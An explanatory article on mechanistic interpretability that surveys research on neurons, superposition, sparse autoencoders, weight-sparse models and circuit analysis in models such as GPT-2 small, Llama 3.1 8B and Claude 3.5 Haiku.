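Many of the largest current models use a design called mixture of experts, which replaces the single block of neurons in a layer with many smaller blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts. The network runs only the highest-scoring ones and adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores, so only some of the parameters in a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are active for any one token. If a layer had 32 experts and the router picked four, there would be 35,960 possible selections in that layer alone.

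*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) proposes that each expert handles a collection of narrow, unrelated features. The design would be easy to understand if each expert dealt with one subject, such as law or chemistry, but the paper reports that explanations assuming this have mostly failed. Describing experts as collections of features explained the routing in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b about 65 percent more accurately than earlier methods, which relied on token statistics.

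*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence about the neurons inside experts. It compares many models and reports that these neurons respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary layers do, and that the difference grows as the router selects a smaller share of the experts. An expert can still do several unrelated jobs if it uses separate neurons for each.

A head can read from more places in a longer text. Each head in GPT-2 small computes 524,800 attention weights on a text of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts. On a text of a million tokens, a head that could read every earlier token would compute about 500 billion. The layers may also interact more as a text goes on. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted about one more correction between neighbouring layers for every 1,000 tokens of context.

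A long answer adds another kind of depth, because a language model produces one token per run and that token becomes part of the input to the next run. An answer of 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 runs, and each run can use what the earlier ones computed. The program that runs the model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model gives, so an unlikely choice near the beginning can change everything after it. If the model can use tools, it may write a search query or code for another program to run, and the result enters the text as new tokens. A mistake in the final answer may then come from a web page rather than from any head or neuron. All the self-repair experiments above measured the prediction of a single token, so they do not show how a missing part would affect a long answer.

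### Architectures designed to be readable

Some researchers try to build networks that are easier to understand. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), such models typically do worse than ordinary ones on large and complex tasks. One approach is to pass the network's predictions through a layer of concepts that people can name. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a language model with more than 100,000 such concepts, far more than earlier models of this kind. Another approach is to make a model's experts, the subnetworks it chooses between, so small that each can write in only one direction. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 15 percent of such experts specialised in a single category of words, such as places, numbers or money.

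In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections. The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without making it fail. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than the part left in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

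The researchers also found that one model judged how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. From this they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and mislead the model. It did, and long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability.

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, fewer than GPT-2 small has. They do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones, but they hope to use them as simplified stand-ins for ordinary models. In early tests, they changed an ordinary model's behaviour by adjusting a sparse model trained alongside it.

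In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme later questioned how the team had isolated the relevant parts. The researcher repeated the study on English text and also found that sparse models usually needed fewer parts. But the same procedure could find parts for a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 units did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about ten units for predicting the correct pronoun. Removing certain parts can evidently create a behaviour that the full network does not have. This is a fault in the removal procedure, and the researcher takes no position on whether sparse training itself is a good idea.

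In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where in a large body of text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered. A weight counted as explained only if the rule also worked reliably on new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15 percent of the sampled nonzero weights passed. The fairest comparison is between two other models, one sparse and one ordinary, that share the same design and training text. In that comparison, 9.6 percent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 percent in the ordinary one.

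Most of the nonzero weights in even the sparsest models therefore still lack a short description. Gao and colleagues found a similar limit in their more complex tasks, where a single concept was often spread over several units that also had other functions.

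## What individual neurons represent

Most networks in use have dense weights, so researchers have also studied what individual neurons represent in such networks. A network has far fewer neurons than parameters. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, and a person who spent a minute on each would finish in about four months of full-time work. If the neurons of a large network were as easy to interpret as the two in the XOR network, a person could describe the whole network one neuron at a time.

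### The cat-and-car neuron

Early studies of image networks were encouraging. *Curve detectors*, a study of neurons that respond to curved edges, mentions earlier reports of neurons that seemed to detect eyes, heads and cars. The study's researchers believed that people could reverse engineer a network completely if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, but they already knew that some neurons did not fit this description.

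To find out what a neuron in an image network responds to, researchers collect the pictures that activate it most. They can also start from random noise and adjust the pixels to maximize the activation. These methods showed that neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google developed in 2014, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, nobody could see an underlying feature that cats and cars shared, and the neuron seemed to represent two unrelated features.

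Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55 in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, so an observer who looks only at that neuron cannot tell which of them is in the picture. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A list of everything known to activate a neuron may also leave out inputs that nobody has tried.

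### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. If each neuron stood for one feature, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 features, as *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains. It can represent more if each feature corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap.

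Suppose a network has room for only two numbers but has to record five features, each either on or off. It can treat the two numbers as a point on a sheet of paper and give each feature an arrow of length 1, with the five arrows 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. To record an input, it adds up the arrows of the features that are on. To read a feature back, it computes:

reading = ReLU(feature's arrow · stored point − 0.309)

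The dot product of two arrows of length 1 depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for an arrow with itself, 0.309 for arrows 72 degrees apart and −0.809 for arrows 144 degrees apart. If only the feature at 0 degrees is on, its reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its two neighbours get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and ReLU turns the negative results for the other two into 0. Only the correct feature has a nonzero output, though that output is smaller than the feature's original value.

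| Features on | Reading at 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 72° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 144° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two neighbouring features are also recovered correctly when both are on, but two features 144 degrees apart are not. For example, the arrows at 0 and 144 degrees add up to an arrow of length 0.618 that points at 72 degrees. Both active features are then read as zero, and the inactive feature between them is read as 0.309. Five of the ten possible pairs fail in this way.

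Such errors matter more when features are often on together. If each feature is on 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together in about one input in a thousand. The pentagon's average squared error, summed over the five features, is then about 0.006, compared with about 0.03 for a network that stores two features perfectly and always outputs zero for the other three. If each feature is on half the time, two or more are on together in 81 percent of inputs, and the pentagon does worse. Its average error is about 1.47, compared with 0.75 for a network that stores two features and outputs one half for each of the others.

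In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and Harvard trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Most properties of real text, such as being about baseball or written in Korean, are at least this rare. Large networks also have far more room for features. In a list of 768 numbers, like the residual stream of GPT-2 small, two random directions are typically almost at right angles, with a dot product of about 0.036 in size.

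Superposition would make neurons look polysemantic. In the pentagon, the first of the two stored numbers is 1 for the feature at 0 degrees, 0.309 for each of its two neighbours and −0.809 for each of the other two. If that number were a neuron's activation, the neuron would respond to all five features.

But a neuron can look polysemantic for other reasons. One reply to the online essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a model may use a limited number of concepts that people do not recognise. A researcher who knew little thermodynamics might see only an odd assortment of examples in a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system.

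### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, researchers can try to recover those directions. They have usually used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the first one's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list.

Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Each token gives a list x, which in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f with one number per feature, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

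f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, and b and b_enc are lists of constants. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. Gradient descent adjusts the autoencoder, leaving the language model alone, to reduce this loss:

loss = sum of (x_i − x̂_i)² + λ × sum of f_j

The first part penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises activity so that the autoencoder learns to describe each list with few features. Researchers choose λ to balance the two, and they usually fix the length of every column of W_dec at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the activity penalty without using fewer features, by making f smaller and the columns longer.

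After training, a person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and names it. The method has found things that people had missed when studying single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the cat-and-car network. The autoencoders revealed extra curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, and split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts.

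The loss also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly features are on. If one feature is on with strength 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss for a reading of f is (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is lowest at f = 0.9. More seriously, the loss can be lower for the wrong features than for the right ones. Suppose an autoencoder has already learned the five correct directions in the pentagon, and the features at 0 and 144 degrees are both on. It can rebuild the point exactly with those two features, at a penalty of 2λ, or with the feature at 72 degrees alone, at a penalty of only 0.618λ.

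### Doubts about the features

Autoencoders leave part of the activations out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the activations in a model's residual stream with those rebuilt by one of the best autoencoders of the time. The model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The missing part may matter for the behaviour a researcher wants to explain.

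*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two more faults, splitting and absorption. A feature splits when a longer list replaces it with several narrower ones, so the list's length affects which concepts the network appears to have. In absorption, a narrow feature takes over part of a general one. For example, an autoencoder might have one feature for words that begin with "s" and another for "snake". If the direction for "snake" already includes the direction for "begins with s", one feature is enough for that word, and the penalty is lower. The general feature then doesn't activate on "snake", and anyone who relies on its name will be wrong about that word.

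A feature's name can also be too narrow. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature that seemed to mean "God" but might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

Researchers have also tested sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. The resulting features scored similarly to those from trained networks on the usual measures, including how well a short description predicts where a feature is active. One possible reason is that text itself has structure, and random weights preserve much of it. For instance, a feature can respond to one particular word without any training. The same study found some features in trained networks that clearly came from learning. The result therefore casts more doubt on the scores than on the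 whole method, because a high score alone cannot show that a feature is something the network learned to use.

A second test is whether repeated training finds the same features. Two researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, trained autoencoders on the same activations of a Llama model, changing only the autoencoders' random starting values. Each run produced a list of about 131,000 features, and only about 30 percent appeared in both. If the lists were inventories of what the model contains, they should have matched much better. The unmatched features might still be real, with each run finding a different selection, or they might be different ways of dividing up the same activations. Méloux and colleagues found a similar problem with small XOR networks, where hundreds of different interpretations fit.

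Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) noted in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that earlier work had suggested sparse autoencoder features were cleaner than neurons, but had not quantitatively compared how concepts activate the two.

### A new explanation for an old neuron

Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 study that presented the famous cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, as a mixture, but took back that interpretation in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable without a sparse autoencoder.

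Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to V shapes, which appear in both pointed cat faces and cars seen at an angle. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. "V shapes" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it is shorter and covers more cases. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars. The revision does not settle how much of the neuron's response depends on shape alone.

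Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron adds meanings during training that are related to those it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the last stage would probably find the combination arbitrary.

Other neurons turned out to have one meaning that was hard to see. Cammarata, quoted by the blogger thezvi, describes a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded characters and to some Bengali. The decoded strings and the translated Bengali also contained words with "pr". Cammarata concludes that calling a neuron polysemantic often means that the observer has no good explanation for it yet.

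The evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 also included a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. If the network had stored the car feature this way, a later neuron should have recovered it from that combination of neurons. Cammarata found no neuron that did, and knows of no other published circuit with this pattern. The essay attributes the unreadable last layer to faults in the architecture. With later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

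*The Missing Curve Detectors* fits this account less easily, because its extra detectors came from early layers and Cammarata places the architectural problem in later ones. The account also leaves the 2022 toy-network result intact. That result shows only that training can produce superposition when features are rare and space is limited, whereas Cammarata's argument is about how often superposition occurs in real networks.

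### What the percentages measure

Most accounts of the essay cite three figures. These measure different things, so they can't be read as a rise from 1.7 percent to 90 percent.

| Figure | Neurons examined | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | all 307,200 in GPT-2 XL | a short explanation accounted for over half of the variation in the neuron's activation |
| about 70% (2026) | a random 500 in GPT-2 XL | the neuron had one main meaning |
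| about 90% (2026) | neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | the pole had one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The 1.7 percent figure comes from an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. A language model, GPT-4, read passages on which a neuron was active and wrote an explanation. It then used only that explanation to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other passages, and a program compared the guesses with the real values. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that 5,203 neurons passed. Cammarata calls this the project's most generous measure. A neuron with a single clear meaning could fail if GPT-4 described it badly, or if a correct description did not predict how strongly the neuron would respond.

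Hindustan Times reports the 70 percent figure for the same network, GPT-2 XL, whose weights have not changed since 2019, so the increase cannot come from changes in the neurons. Some of it comes from better tools, since Cammarata worked with modern AI systems. Some also comes from a change in the question, from whether the explanation predicts the activations to whether there is one main meaning. Chance explains little of the increase, because a sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. Scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 method would show how much of the increase is due to the tools.

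The 90 percent figure is for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from Alibaba. A neuron in that model multiplies two quantities together, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, whereas the nonlinear function in GPT-2 XL lets almost nothing negative through. The figure counts each side, or pole, separately. A neuron whose positive side responds to one thing and whose negative side responds to something unrelated therefore counts as two clean poles, though an audit of whole neurons would count it as a mixture. Cammarata estimates that about 7 percent of poles have two related jobs and that 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

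The essay calls these audits preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on the thresholds chosen. One threshold is how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the Titanic, but weakly for other voyages and steam engines too. Another is how similar two things must be to count as one, such as the same idiom in two languages. Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely, counting only strong activations, and found that about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, which is a weaker standard than having a single function.

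*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies at least five criteria that researchers use for calling a unit monosemantic: it responds to a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects one concept, it has a short description, it plays a single causal role, or nobody can split it into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another, so counts like these depend on which one researchers use. The "do it yourself" neuron probably doesn't respond to a coherent set of inputs, but it could still qualify in Cammarata's audit as having one main job with offshoots.

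### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The essay gives this objection some support, because Cammarata recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a neuron and still disagree about whether it is clean.

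According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a harmful plan when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's description would reveal this. A looser or stricter definition would not help, because the meaning lies in the combination. Even if every neuron in a network had a clear meaning of its own, the network could still use patterns across neurons to represent something else.

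The number of neurons also remains a problem. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and so about 3.3 million poles. If only 2 percent lacked an explanation, that would still be some 65,000 poles, and nobody could keep the other 3.2 million descriptions in mind. The blogger thezvi considers the essay important work but says it did not show an "apples-to-apples jump" from 1.7 to 90 percent, and he describes some of the excitement around it as out of hand.

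### Testing descriptions on new text

An imaginative observer can find a common theme in almost any set of examples, so a description of a neuron needs to be tested on what it predicts. Goodfire published tests of this kind in November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and wrote descriptions of those neurons.

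Another language model judged from a description alone whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, because a rough idea of the topic is often enough to tell a relevant passage from a random one. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions were wrong.

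Tigges and colleagues also grouped the situations in which a neuron affects the model into "modes." Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were polysemantic, and one that mostly concerned Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

These results apply best to strong activations. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations of neurons in the experts, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent, which they call a modest effect. Kaplan and colleagues found a rule for how loss falls with size in older models, and under that rule, losing about a third of the parameters would raise loss by the same amount. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that weak activations contribute somewhat to the model's performance.

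*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) approaches the same problem by linking each concept to a range of activation within a neuron. Changing only the activations in that range manipulated the concept with much less damage to other concepts than disabling the whole neuron. This suggests that some neurons represent several concepts, but at different levels of activation.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but noted that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Researchers describe a neuron from the texts they have tried, so if those texts had not included tornadoes, the Colorado neuron would have seemed to respond only to Colorado.

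### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most of this debate concerns what activates a neuron, but researchers can also study what the neuron does once it is active. Although many different inputs can activate it, it always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by a positive or negative number that varies with the input.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined these additions in open models. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An observer who saw only those inputs would probably call it polysemantic, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description based on what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

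Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not contradict the earlier reports of polysemantic neurons, since a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have one consistent effect. When they moved a neuron's addition to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were more spread out, so the researchers usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

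In their second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. They found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's list to change the model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods.

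*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) studies neurons without running the model, by comparing their weights with the model's vocabulary. If a neuron stands for one concept, a few tokens should match its weights far better than the rest. The paper uses this pattern to separate the parts of neurons that mix concepts, so its method assumes that some neurons represent more than one.

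### How many neurons a task needs

Researchers also had another reason to prefer autoencoder features: explanations in terms of neurons seemed to need far too many neurons. Arora and colleagues tested this belief in January 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B. They used sentence openings such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". Some openings put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

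For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of openings to estimate how much each neuron affected the model's preference for the right verb. They then replaced the activations of all but the highest-ranked neurons with their averages and checked, on 40 further pairs, whether the preference survived. They also replaced only the highest-ranked neurons' activations to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons passed both checks almost perfectly, counting the same neuron at two tokens as two. The model has more than 450,000 neurons.

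Autoencoder features did no better than neurons. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the output of the whole neuron layer, where the neurons' contributions are added together. Single numbers in that output, like those in the residual stream, don't necessarily mean anything. Using the neurons themselves made the selection about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect removed the remaining difference between neurons and features.

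Subject-verb agreement is a simple rule, and the test sentences followed fixed patterns. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of a given city's state. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for separate steps, such as going from the city to its state. Changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

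## How researchers explain a single behaviour, and what it costs

The neurons that Arora and colleagues picked out for state capitals explain only one of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviours. Interpretability researchers often work this way, choosing one narrow behaviour and then looking for the circuit that produces it. Their tools have changed a good deal since 2022, but they still work in much the same order.

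### The order of work

Researchers start with a behaviour that a program can score, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". They then pair each input with one that differs only in the detail that should change the answer, such as "The parent". Anything the network computes identically for both inputs can't explain why it favours a different verb for each.

Researchers use activation patching to find the parts of a network that carry the difference between two contrasting inputs. They run the network on one input and record its activations. Then they run it on the other input, replace one part's activation with the recorded value, and let the rest of the calculation continue. If the output shifts towards the answer for the recorded input, that part carries some of the relevant information.

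We can try this on the XOR network. On (1, 1), h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the output is 0. On (0, 1), h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1. If we run the network on (1, 1) but give h2 its value from the (0, 1) run, the output is 2 − 2 × 0 = 2. If we give h1 its value from that run instead, the output is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. The first swap raises the output by 2 and the second lowers it by 1, which adds up to the difference of 1 between the two runs. But both swaps give outputs that the network never produces on its four intended inputs, because none of those inputs gives h1 = 2 with h2 = 0, or h1 = 1 with h2 = 1. Swaps in large networks can also create states that the network would not reach by itself.

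Once they have located the parts that matter, researchers look at what each one reads and writes, and guess its role. A guess implies what should happen if they change that part in some particular way, so they make the change and see. Finally, they measure how much of the behaviour the proposed circuit recovers. Arora and colleagues replace everything outside the circuit with its average activation and compute:

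recovered share = (circuit's score − baseline) ÷ (full model's score − baseline)

The baseline is the score when researchers replace every part's output with its average. If the right verb scores 4 logits above the wrong one in the full model, 3.1 in the circuit and 1 in the baseline, the circuit recovers 2.1 of the 3 logits between the baseline and the full model, or 70 percent.

Researchers call this share the circuit's faithfulness. In general, an explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the network actually computed, and the score measures only part of that. A high score shows that the chosen parts are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that anyone has correctly described what those parts do.

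### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37, because the count starts again at 0 after 112. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this kind of sum. It has one layer, four heads, 512 neurons and about 226,000 parameters, few enough for a person to read in under three days at one a second without sleep. The researchers did not need contrasting pairs because they could run all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

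They noticed that the activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform, the standard tool for splitting a signal into waves of different frequencies, showed that the network relied on just five frequencies out of a possible 56. From the weights, they worked out what it does with each one. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk ÷ 113. The network then computes:

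cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

score(c) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

We can picture a clock hand that moves k hours for every unit. The embedding turns each input number into a hand position, stored as a sine and a cosine. The attention heads and neurons combine the two positions into the position for the sum. The last step compares that position with the position for each possible answer c and gives a score of 1 when they match.

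With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, with k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high moves the hand by 112 hours, one short of a full circle, and scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.99 with k = 35, another of the network's frequencies. The other three are 41, 42 and 52. If we add up the scores from all five with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and no wrong answer gets more than about 2.6.

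Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing the activations of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines, each using a single frequency. The loss rose by 3 percent and the accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest of what the network had learned was slightly hurting its performance. The other 79 neurons did not fit a single frequency as well, but the account is still close to a complete explanation of the network.

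The explanation also solved a puzzle about training. The network soon got every training example right but failed on other sums until about the 10,000th pass through the data, when it suddenly began to succeed. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the clock method had been growing gradually since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came later, as a penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised. The researchers could interpret the weights recorded during training only after they understood the finished network.

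The researchers say that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort", and it does not apply directly even to closely related networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same sum.

For a while, multiplication looked much harder to explain. When researchers applied the Fourier transform to networks that had learned to multiply on such a clock, they found every frequency in use and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of transform, which suits addition. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and clock arithmetic has its own version of them. On a clock with 7 hours, 3² comes to 2 and 3³ comes to 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which comes to 5, and this is also where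 12 falls on that clock. A transform based on these exponents again gave a few clean frequencies, so the networks were more interpretable than they had looked.

### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

Adding on a clock is an artificial task, and the network that learned it could do nothing else. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, which had learned from ordinary text. They looked for the circuit it uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

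For contrast, they used the same sentence patterns with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing marks one of them as the answer. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a refined form of swapping. Path patching replaces only what one head sends directly to a chosen destination and leaves the other heads' activations unchanged, which separates the head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

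Three heads in late layers directly raised the margin of "Mary" over "John". On average, they gave 59 percent of their attention to "Mary". Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whichever name they read from. To test this, they calculated what each head would write if it read only from a given name. In more than 95 percent of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

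They then asked what makes these heads read from "Mary", traced that to four earlier heads, and continued in the same way. The full circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds.

| Kind of head | Acts at | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | the word after the first "John" | marks that word as coming after "John" |
| Duplicate token | the second "John" | finds the first "John" and passes on its position |
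| Induction | the second "John" | does the same by using the marks of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | the final "to" | reads from the second "John" and turns the name movers away from that name |
| Name mover | the final "to" | copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | the final "to" | lowers the score of the name it reads from |
| Backup name mover | the final "to" | copies the name if the name movers are missing |

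Together, these heads list the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Surprisingly, the heads that detect the repetition mainly pass on where the first "John" stands, and hardly anything about which name it is. The researchers measured how far the margin fell when they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output. False information about the position produced a fall at least 88 percent as large, while changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8 percent of the effect.

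When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average, the 26 heads recovered 87 percent of the model's margin. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. If a model had two identical circuits working side by side, for example, either would pass the test alone even though it left out the other.

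Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the circuit and the whole model still agreed after the same heads were removed from both. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or removed all the heads of one kind. But when a program searched for the most damaging selections, the two differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87 percent of the original margin. These selections usually mixed heads of several kinds, and the researchers could not say what they had in common.

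Wang and colleagues left the neuron layers unexplained. Disabling any single layer after the first did little harm, but disabling all the later ones together made the model fail. The researchers also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads read from the positions they do, and they skipped some checks for lack of time. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not read from the names.

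The circuit did let the researchers predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

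GPT-2 small was already an old model in 2022, but researchers still use this task to test new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because so much earlier work was available for comparison. The task's fame makes it less suitable for testing automated tools, because an AI system that appears to discover the published circuit may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which the language model GPT-5 describes that circuit.

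### From Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published explanations of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it was selling at the time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Haiku. The researchers considered whole attention heads too coarse a unit, since one head can do many unrelated jobs, and single neurons too hard to interpret.

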